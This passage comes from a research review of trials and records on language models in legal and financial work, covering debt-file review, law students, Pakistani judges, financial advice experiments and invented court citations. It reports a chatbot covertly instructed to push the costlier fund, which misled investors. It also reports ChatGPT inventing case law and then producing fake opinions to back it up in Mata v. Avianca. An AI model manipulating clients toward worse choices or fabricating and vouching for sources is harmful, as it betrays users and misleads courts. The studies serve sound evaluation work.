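Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of work, because most files meet most requirements. The 204 reviews involved 1,428 separate checks, and the answer key recorded a defect in only 89 of them. A reviewer who approved everything would score 93.8%, slightly more than the students who used the assistant. The court would get the same score, because it had granted judgment in all of these cases.

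It is more useful to count the defects that students caught:

| Effect of the defect | Reviews with such a defect | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court should refuse judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Court should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Company should amend its papers | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The assistant clearly helped students catch inflated amounts, but with the most serious defects it led to only one more catch in 11, which is very weak evidence. Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. In cases with no disqualifying defect, students reported one 18% of the time without the assistant and 9% of the time with it. Fewer false alarms mainly benefit debt buyers whose papers are in order.

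The answer key is also uncertain. The students who prepared it agreed with each other on the balance owed 92% of the time, and the researchers settled disagreements by taking the majority answer. Students using the assistant matched the final key 95% of the time, so some of their remaining errors may have been defensible readings of the file.

### From students to court staff

The experiment's conditions may not hold in a real court. Its unaided students caught eight of 11 disqualifying defects. The court rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although six had such defects. The unaided group was therefore a poor proxy for the court.

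Worledge and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative. The students had more time than court staff and worked through an explicit checklist, while the court does not use a standard one. Staff who catch almost nothing also have more room to improve. This is plausible, but it depends on why the court rejects so little. If staff miss defects because they are rushed, the assistant should help a great deal. If they notice the defects but let them pass because the judges read the rules leniently, another warning will change little. The court could check this with little effort by showing staff the six files with the defects marked and asking whether they would reject them.

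The checklist may also account for some of the improvement. A court could adopt a checklist without buying any software. A trial with a third group, working at the court's normal pace without a checklist, would show how much the checklist alone contributed.

The time saving may not carry over to court staff either. Students checking seven requirements took about 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. Court staff already average four minutes on a longer list, so any benefit to the court would probably have to be better reviews rather than faster ones. Staff who review hundreds of cases may also stop opening the highlighted passages after a few weeks, which a four-hour session could not reveal. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court to examine long-term effects.

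### Drafting and analysis by law students

Reviewing a debt file mostly means finding facts, but other trials have tested the open-ended writing that junior lawyers do. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an early trial, run with GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. Sixty students each completed four tasks, such as drafting a contract. GPT-4 cut the time by 12% to 32%, but the change in quality ranged from −0.07 to +0.24 on a four-point grading scale.

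Newer tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave six assignments to 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database. Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the gains as 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the one transactional document, a non-disclosure agreement.

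The work became clearer and better organised, but not consistently more accurate. o1-preview also deepened the analysis on three assignments. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent AI reduced accuracy on one assignment. Graders found 11 invented facts or sources in work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four with no AI. With about 250 pieces of work in each condition, the difference between three and four is too small to be meaningful.

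Clear writing is valuable in law, where the aim is often to persuade someone. But it is still a proxy outcome, and the Kenyan clinics are a reason for caution, because reviewers there preferred the assisted treatment plans even though patients' health did not clearly improve.

The trial is best known for its productivity gains, which the journal version reports as 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's registration, defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes students reported spending. By this measure, writing two memos that each score 3 is as productive as writing one that scores 6 in the same total time, although a client cannot use two poor memos in place of a good one.

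The productivity gains also look larger than the changes in time and quality would suggest. The earlier working paper put o1-preview's largest productivity gain at 140%. Its largest quality gain and largest time saving were both 28%, and even if both came from the same assignment, they would combine to a gain of 78% (1.28 / 0.72 = 1.78). The difference is probably because averaging each student's ratio of quality to time gives great weight to the few who finished very quickly. A law firm estimating its savings should use the time and quality figures separately.

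### Reasoning after the tool is gone

A lawyer who uses AI to prepare a case may have to argue it in court without help. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early use of AI weakens later reasoning. About 100 Minnesota students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and summarise a legal rule, and a randomly chosen group did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, everyone answered six closed-book questions and wrote a memo applying the rule to new facts. In the last 20 minutes, everyone revised the memo with AI.

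The first summaries were 50% to 70% better with AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The same students did better on the second memo, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that this advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first summary. He infers that AI helped the students understand the rule.

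Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students could consult their own summaries while writing the second memo. Those who had used AI therefore had better notes, which could explain the result more simply than better understanding would. The closed-book questions test understanding more directly. They showed no harm from AI, but a test with six questions could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

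The revision stage was more worrying, as weak memos improved but strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students deferred too much to the model and let it blur careful wording. That may well be right, but chance alone would produce some of this pattern. If two gradings of the same unchanged memos had a correlation of 0.7, memos that scored ten points above average the first time would average only seven points above it the second time. Every student revised with AI, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the decline was real.

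Schwarcz acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how years of reliance on AI would affect a lawyer's skills. The experiment does suggest that a firm should be wary of last-minute AI edits to work that is already good.

### Judges and practising lawyers

The largest trial of a language model in legal work, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomised 1,559 judges in Pakistan's trial courts. Of these, 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the tool and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the tool but only the general course.

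Unlike the student trials, this one has data on real court output. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, when a fifth of its judges had the tool and the specific training. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

The increase seems too large for the tool to have caused. If the other judges' output stayed the same, the trained fifth of judges must have resolved about 32% more cases each. The average judge decides 115 cases a month, so each trained judge would have resolved about 36 extra cases a month using roughly 23 prompts. The comparison between districts is also weaker than the randomisation of judges suggests, because a district's share of trained judges depends partly on how many volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may have been modernising in other ways. Their earlier trends were similar to those of other districts,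 which is some reassurance, but the records cover only one year after the first training.

Appeals are also an incomplete measure of whether the judges decided correctly, and higher courts may take years to reverse a decision. The researchers therefore had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later opinion as better about 59% of the time for judges trained on JudgeGPT and 42% for the control group. Its choices agreed with those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other, but a language model may still favor prose that another model has polished.

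About a fifth of the judges' prompts asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasons with little guidance. The logs do not show how carefully the judges checked the replies. Evidence from older tools suggests that judges rely on them too little. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic risk scores for defendants, describes a field trial of 1,891 cases in which the scores had no detectable effect. It also cites evidence that judges paid less attention to such recommendations over time. This is only mild reassurance about language models, because a score is much easier to ignore than a finished draft.

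Trials with practising lawyers have mostly measured opinions and speed. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people paid AI tools for one to two months. Ninety per cent of participants reported higher productivity, but Chien and Kim randomised only the extra support that some received, so there was no comparison group without the tools. After the law firm Ashurst ran its own trials, 77% of the lawyers surveyed said AI helped them reach a first draft sooner, according to Legal Futures' *GenAI helps lawyers overcome ‘blank page syndrome’*. A faster first draft saves money only if corrections don't take up the time saved.

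### Trials without an opponent

None of these trials measured how an opponent responds. Graders scored the students' persuasive letters, but nobody had to decide whether to give in to one. The Pakistani trial counted resolved cases and appeals but did not test whether lawyers changed their arguments once they knew a judge used JudgeGPT.

Even in the Los Angeles cases, where the debtor is absent, the debt buyer can adapt. If the court started to enforce the requirements, some companies would supply the missing documents, as the law intends, and others might drop their weakest claims. A company that files thousands of cases could also learn which defects the assistant tends to miss. Worledge and colleagues add that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases, and the court could then need the time it saves just to keep up.

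## Controlled experiments on financial advice and decisions

The students in the legal trials produced documents that experts could grade. Financial advice leads to a choice, such as how much of a pension to hold in shares, and a choice that suits one client can be reckless for another. Researchers have therefore measured what people chose or believed after receiving a model's advice, usually with little or no money at stake.

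### When the adviser misreads the client

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, asked people to play investors and talk to an adviser built on the small model Llama-3.1 8B. The adviser first asked about preferences, for instance whether the client liked steady or volatile shares, and then discussed particular companies with her. The researchers compared participants' rankings of the shares with an expert's. These are the results for the 60 participants they analysed:

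| Adviser | Correlation with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 |
| Personalised | 0.31 |
| Personalised, and understood the client | 0.48 |
| Personalised, but misunderstood the client | −0.23 |

If 0.31 is a simple average of the two figures below it, the model correctly assessed its client in about three-quarters of conversations. In the rest, personal advice was worse than generic advice, presumably because the model argued for shares that suited a different client.

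The −0.23 figure comes from few conversations, and the misunderstandings were not random. A client with conflicting wishes is harder to understand and to advise, so fixing the misunderstandings would probably not raise the figure to 0.48 for every client. Still, an adviser that personalises its advice needs a way to check that it has understood the client, such as reading her preferences back to her.

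### Why satisfied clients are weak evidence

Participants did not notice the difference and rated the personalised and generic advisers almost the same. They preferred an adviser with an extroverted personality even though it gave worse advice.

A proxy outcome must rank the options in the same order as the result that matters, even if the values differ. A firm that tested these advisers on its clients and kept the one with the higher ratings would have launched the worse one. This problem is likely to be general, because clients can judge whether an adviser is friendly and clear but lack the knowledge to judge whether the advice suits them. Waiting for results does not help much, because a client whose fund has lost money after five years cannot easily tell whether bad advice or bad luck caused the loss.

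People may also like an adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or made it without a discussion. They preferred the model's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. Fewer than 150 people made the decision in each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. There is also no correct amount to donate. Satisfaction ratings can still help a firm predict whether clients will come back, though that is more a commercial question than one about the advice.

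### Talking people out of mistakes

Some financial beliefs are simply wrong, so researchers have a correct answer to compare them with. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) ran three preregistered studies (they published their plans before collecting data) on ten common misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts future returns. Each participant rated their agreement from −100 to 100, then worked on the misconception they held most strongly.

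The first study used GPT-4o to present finance professors' arguments against a misconception. Each of the 239 participants also discussed a neutral statement with no right answer. Belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, or about 18 points more after adjusting for the initial strength of each belief. Belief in the misconception settled near zero, which means people became unsure instead of adopting the opposite view. The change was still present ten days later among those who returned.

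The second study, with 721 participants, tested whether talking to the model reduces belief in financial misconceptions only when the model is instructed to correct them. When the researchers gave it that instruction, belief fell 49 points more than in a control group that spent the time defining financial terms. When they told it only to discuss the misconception, average belief changed no more than in the control group. But belief rose by at least five points for 27.6% of the people in these discussions, compared with 10.8% of the control group and about 20% of people who wrote out their own reasons without a model. These increases may reflect GPT-4o's own errors, since it sometimes agreed with the misconceptions when the researchers asked it about each one five times.

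Two features of the experiment make the 49-point effect less certain. Only the corrective group had a conversation of several turns, so the groups differed in the length of the exchange as well as its purpose. The researchers also excluded 24% of the corrective group, partly for going off topic, but only 1% to 5% of the others. If everyone they excluded had behaved like the control group, the effect would be about 37 points, which is still large. The entrenchment result is less vulnerable to this second problem, because few people dropped out of either group in that comparison.

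In the third study, with 289 participants, arguments matched to a person's level of financial knowledge reduced belief by 54 points, while arguments well below that level reduced it by about 26. People also rated the simpler arguments as less convincing and the chatbot as less competent, so in this study their ratings did reflect how much the arguments persuaded them, though persuasion helps the client only if the model is right.

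Ross and colleagues measured beliefs, not behaviour, and someone who stops trusting past performance may still keep the same funds. The more useful finding for a firm is that the same model reduced misconceptions under one instruction and strengthened some under another. A test of GPT-4o as a tutor is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform as a general assistant, and a BenchmarkCard for financial advice should record the instructions the model received.

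### How questions shape advice

How clients word their requests also matters. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and ask it for advice on spending and investing. Of these, 952 gave usable answers. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% of people mentioned a dollar amount.

To estimate what GPT-5.2's advice would do over a lifetime, the researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest. Each simulated year worked like this:

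1. The program picked a prompt by a real person of similar age, income and employment status.
2. It replaced the figures in the prompt with the simulated person's own.
3. GPT-5.2 gave its advice.
4. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. The program drew that year's changes in income, employment and asset prices, and moved on to the next year.

One example pairs a simulated 26-year-old earning $68,810 with a prompt from somebody who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund and investing perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay, "adjust to comfort". The second model converted this advice into $12,445 for diversified share funds and $5,400 for bonds. A real client would have to choose a percentage herself, and the two ends of the range are almost $6,900 a year apart. The simulation makes that choice for her, so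 it leaves out part of decision mediation.

The advice was generally sensible. Almost everyone who followed it would have more than $10,000 in savings by 30 and would own shares, mostly through diversified funds. But it led to sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them. Advice from a detailed prompt written by the researchers made spending smoother, which suggests that people's own questions caused part of this problem.

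Prompts written by men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than prompts written by women, largely because the model recommended more shares in response to them. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added randomly chosen labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the difference in recommended share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the model treating otherwise identical prompts differently based on the stated gender. An audit that changes only the label would detect just the second effect. Collecting prompts from real users, as in the clinical method, would reveal both.

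The 5% effect is modelled, because no one has yet followed a chatbot's advice for 40 years. The simulated people also follow the advice exactly every year.

### How much advice reaches the portfolio

Real people follow advice only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their portfolio. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive recommendation and GPT-4o a cautious one from the same table of products. Participants earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

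The researchers measured pass-through, the share of the difference between the two recommendations that appeared in people's final portfolios:

pass-through = difference between the groups' final portfolios / difference between the recommendations

Pass-through was 37%, with a confidence interval from 30% to 43%. Four in five participants revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway toward the advice. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect on pass-through.

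People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with higher expected returns and more volatility, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios did not detectably differ. A pension provider's choice of model would therefore have changed how much risk its customers took without giving either group a better return for the risk it took.

Participants were also poor judges of the advice. Twenty-seven per cent believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%.

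If people also act on only 37% of the difference in lifetime advice, the 5% wealth gap might shrink to about 2%. But people may ask more than once, and someone who consults a model every year and moves 37% of the remaining distance toward its recommendation each time will be 75% of the way there after three years (1 − 0.63³). This experiment measured only the response to a single recommendation. How often people return and whether they get consistent advice matter just as much.

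### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

To tell whether advice improves a choice, researchers need a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built one from fund fees. Investors first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. If x is the amount invested, β the charge on each purchase and α the share of the final value taken as a management fee, the payout is proportional to

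(x − β)(1 − α)

Fund A charged a fixed fee of 2 units plus 9% of the remainder, and Fund B charged 6 units plus 3% of the remainder. For somebody investing 50 units, A leaves 43.68 after fees and B leaves 42.68, so A is better however the index moves. For somebody investing 100 units, B is better because it leaves 91.18, compared with 89.18 for A.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, and did not tell investors about this instruction. In other groups, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. These are the shares who did so with advice:

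| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

Each of the first three rows covers 600 investors, and the last covers 200. Investors in the second row knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but they followed its chatbot just as readily. They did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so a more specific warning might have worked better. The first chatbot also misled people who would have chosen well alone. The fund with the lower management fee was better for anyone investing at least 67 units. Among these investors, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did after the chatbot had promoted the other fund.

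These figures also show how reliable advice has to be to do any good. If a chatbot promotes the better fund with probability q, it leaves investors no better off than with no advice when

87.2q + 34.4(1 − q) = 63.7

which gives q ≈ 0.55. An honest chatbot should easily beat that, because GPT-5 mini picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to. The danger in this setting is therefore less that the model is wrong than that somebody has told it what to sell. A benchmark run with neutral instructions would not reveal this.

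The study's main weakness is its low stakes. Under its payoff formula, choosing the wrong fund cost participants about 3p on average if they invested 50 units and about 6p if they invested 100, so they had little reason to check a chatbot's arithmetic. People might look harder or ask someone else if their pension were at stake, although savers often overlook fees on real funds. Other experiments also use tiny amounts, such as the £1 that British participants can keep or invest in the financial task in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

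### An incomplete decomposition

The fund experiment comes closest to repeating Raman and colleagues' breakdown of the medical trial:

| Step | Patients naming a condition | Investors choosing a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with all the facts | 95% | 99% |
| Model with a question in the user's own words | 83% | Not measured |
| Model in conversation with the user | 64% | Not measured |
| User's final answer | 34% | 87% |
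| Result in the user's own life | Not measured | Not measured |

The 87% is for a chatbot promoting the better fund. On these figures the mediation gap is 12 points (99 − 87), compared with about −1 for the law students who reviewed debt files. But some of the 12 points may be due to vague advice from the chatbot rather than investors ignoring clear advice, since advisers who made a clear recommendation succeeded more often.

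The second figure is missing because the researchers gave the chatbot the fees and the amount invested, so investors could not leave anything out. The third is missing because the researchers decided in advance which fund the chatbot would promote. No group talked to a chatbot whose only instruction was to help, which is the case most firms would want to know about.

Other experiments cannot fill the gaps because they use different units. Takayanagi's team measured correlations between rankings and Choukhmane's measured shares of wealth, neither of which can sensibly be combined with a percentage of correct choices. A brokerage could collect the whole column from one group of consenting clients. It would need to score the model's recommendation three times, first based on the client's full file, then on her opening question, and finally after a conversation, before checking what she bought.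 Fund fees would make it possible to identify correct answers for at least part of the test, since paying more for the same index is a mistake for any client.

### Experiments with real money

Some field experiments record real money, but most of them test software other than language models. The largest, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), studied debt collection at a Chinese online lender that used both human and automated callers. Each month the lender set aside a random 10% of certain overdue debts. Automated callers handled half of these through the fifth day, while humans handled the other half. On the sixth day, humans took over the automated half as well.

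By day 5, the automated callers had collected less than human callers, a difference equal to 12% of the amount overdue. The gap shrank to 2% by day 10 and 0.8% by day 30, then barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first spoken to a machine were one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

The callers were not generative language models. They sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script in an obviously artificial voice, so current models may do better or worse. The lesson about timing still applies to any system. A five-day trial would have greatly exaggerated the lender's loss and missed the late payments that came afterward. It would also have misjudged a software upgrade that raised collections by three points in the first five days. The upgrade left harder cases for the human callers, who then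 collected three points less, so the total hardly changed.

The amount collected also measures only the lender's outcome. The script could include a suggestion to borrow from family or friends, and a repayment made this way counts as a success in the lender's records regardless of how it affects the borrower.

Choi, Kim and colleagues describe a field experiment by Yang and others in which a savings bank's customers received AI advice before a series of investment decisions. The advice came from a system built for the task, not a general-purpose language model. They also cite a study by Rossi and Utkus, in which automated portfolio services improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, especially for clients who had been poorly diversified. Such services often manage the portfolio themselves, so the results depend much less on clients' own decisions than they would with a chatbot.

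*Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, a registered experiment, recruits members of an online investing community to test whether a model can stop them from selling winners too early and holding on to losers. Recruiting real investors is a step forward, but they make these choices in an experimental task, not in their own accounts.

*Robo-Advising Meets Large Language Models* (Lu, 2025) is a registered trial, now under way, with 28,819 clients of a large Chinese brokerage. About half receive lessons on investment risk and fund performance through an automated adviser. Some of these clients can also question a language model, others can question a human assistant or a simple rule-based chatbot, and the rest get only the lessons. The trial records what clients hold, how often they trade and what they earn. The comparison with the rule-based chatbot is especially valuable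 because it could separate the effect of the language model from the effect of having any chatbot.

The trial has no results yet, and its intervention runs until April 2027. Lu registered it about 17 months after the intervention began, which gives less protection against choosing outcomes to fit the data than registering in advance would. Returns will also be hard to interpret, because if the language model leads clients to buy more shares and the market rises, they will earn more whether or not the advice was good. Fees and trading costs should be informative sooner, since they reduce a client's wealth whichever way the market moves.

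## Records and accounts of models already in use

Worledge and colleagues could not test whether debt buyers would file more cases once they had AI, because researchers set the number of cases in an experiment. Once a model is in general use, public records can show how much people file or trade with it and how others respond. But nobody chose the users at random, and a mistake enters the record only if somebody notices it.

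### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite past decisions to show what the law is, and language models sometimes invent those decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of the resulting court rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. In October 2026, the software vendor Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases out of 2,184, or about two-thirds. American court records are easier to get, so this does not mean that American filers are especially careless.

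Most of the filers had no lawyer. The updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an April 2026 breakdown of 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British collection of confirmed and suspected cases. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more mistakes. That comparison would require knowing how many people in each group used a model, which nobody knows.

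The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline in New York. Charlotin's entry describes what happened:

1. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim.
2. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents.
3. ChatGPT produced at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations, and the lawyers cited them in their filing.
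4. Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases.
5. The claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.
6. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

In the reasons for the decision, the judge discussed both the original error and the fifth step at length. A benchmark could have shown that ChatGPT invents cases, but not that lawyers would rely on ChatGPT to confirm that the cases it invented were real.

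Penalties since then have varied. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a change to one court's rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Fines are a better measure of the court's annoyance than of harm to the client. Charlotin told AFP that some of these lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

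### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of known cases, C, depends on four things:

C = F × u × e × d

F is the number of filings, u is the share that people wrote with a model, e is the chance that such a filing contains an invented citation when it reaches the court, and d is the chance that somebody notices the citation and the case gets into the database. A firm choosing a model wants to know e, but the database gives only C.

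This makes trends hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models, which would mean a lower e. He may be right, but judges who have seen dozens of fake citations may also have stopped writing about each one, which would lower d. The latest figures are also incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were newly found cases from earlier quarters.

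Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, but in 2025 he told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" than he had found. The two statements are compatible, and the count does not show how many cases he missed.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured error rates directly by giving 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and looking up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 versions invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o version 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 6.57%. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one bad citation 22% of the time with the GPT-4o version and 74% of the time with GPT-5.1. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower both figures. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there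 is more to check. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so the results don't contradict Charlotin's view that the models of 2026 are better. The tests also exclude review by lawyers, who may remove fake cases before filing.

An audit of real court filings would test the lawyer's work along with the model's. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did a similar audit of scientific publishing. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. A court could do the same with a random sample of a few hundred briefs. It would also need a sample from before 2022 for comparison, because Liu and colleagues' checking tool found errors in briefs that predate language models too.

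### Mistakes that are harder to look up

Fake citations make up most of the known errors partly because they are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for a case and find that it is not there. Someone has to read a real case to show that a brief misdescribes it, and has to know the best argument to show that the brief left it out.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees, but neither his expertise nor the firm's policy prevented the errors.

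Software can find many citation errors in legal briefs, but it also raises many false warnings. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to a case database. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its F1 score, which averages the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. With 84.4% of errors caught, that score means only about 41% of its warnings were correct. The researchers had corrupted about a quarter of the citations, so this share would be lower in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors.

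Charlotin's database is least likely to include what Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls "arguments that quietly hurt the client". If a client accepts too small a settlement on a chatbot's advice, for example, there is no court decision for Charlotin to find. A firm would therefore be wrong to conclude from the database that citations are the main risk and spend its whole testing budget on them.

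### Trading when ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT sometimes fails for an hour or two at times unrelated to the stock market, so each outage is a little like an experiment that takes the tool away from everyone at once. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses these outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong), a summary from the researchers' university, reports eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell roughly 10% below its usual level, starting about half an hour into the outage. The drop was sharper for companies that had released news that day.

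The main rival explanation is that something else, such as a broker's website, failed at the same time. The researchers searched the news for other failures to rule this out, and the half-hour delay also counts against it, since a broken website would stop orders immediately. The small number of outages is a bigger concern. The data cover many shares, but trading in different shares tends to rise and fall together, so a few quiet afternoons could account for much of the drop.

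A second study, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, supports the effect but estimates it to be smaller. It compared five-minute intervals and found that trading by private investors fell 5.6% during outages (t = −2.30). A placebo test found no significant effect.

Neither figure measures how well the investors were trading. Some may only have postponed their trades until ChatGPT came back. Cheng and colleagues found that prices moved less during outages, in a pattern consistent with less trading by well-informed investors, and that trading with AI made share prices more informative in the long run. An experiment on individual investors could not have measured these effects on the whole market.

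Researchers disagree about which investors gain more from ChatGPT. The drop in volume was larger among institutional investors, and Cheng's team concludes that ChatGPT adds to their advantage. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that reached the opposite conclusion. Chong also mentions a finding that hedge funds using generative AI earn 2% to 4% more a year, after adjustment, than funds that don't, though this may be because better-run funds adopted it sooner.

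### Complaints about banks

Americans can complain about a bank or lender through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, and the company then decides whether to offer money or another remedy. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran 1,134,512 of these complaints through AI-detection software. The share probably written with a model rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. Companies granted relief in 49.3% of the complaints probably written with a model and 39.9% of those probably written by people.

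People who use a model may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that change whether somebody uses a model but affect the result in no other way. They chose the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both in the complainant's postal area. With these, they estimated that using a model raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

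If either feature affected relief directly, the estimate would be wrong. Shin and colleagues therefore checked complaints from before ChatGPT existed and found no significant link between the two features and relief. This result offers limited reassurance because model use varied so little between areas. By their figures, the share of complaints written with a model would be at most about three points higher in an area where nobody speaks English at home than in one where everybody does. That difference would raise the area's relief rate by only 0.2 points (0.03 × 6.9). The check had a margin of error of about one point, so it could have missed a direct effect several times larger than 0.2 points. Such a weak link between the features and model use should also have produced a much wider confidence interval, so the 6.9 probably depends heavily on the ordinary comparison between users and non-users.

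The researchers stress another rival explanation, that models draw in people who would not otherwise have complained and whose cases are different. To address this, they ran three experiments with 1,010 participants. ChatGPT edited real complaints without changing the facts, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised ratings by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, where the edited versions were no longer than the originals. Better presentation therefore seems to help, though the experiments do not show by how many percentage points it would raise the chance of compensation at a real bank.

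The advantage may not last. A polished complaint stands out when models write fewer than one complaint in ten, but if every complaint is polished, companies may stop treating good prose as a sign of a good case. Anyone still writing without help could then be worse off than before.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of them before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. The study used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. The share had been almost flat, but after the release it rose by about three percentage points a year, and by late 2025 it was about eight points above the old trend.

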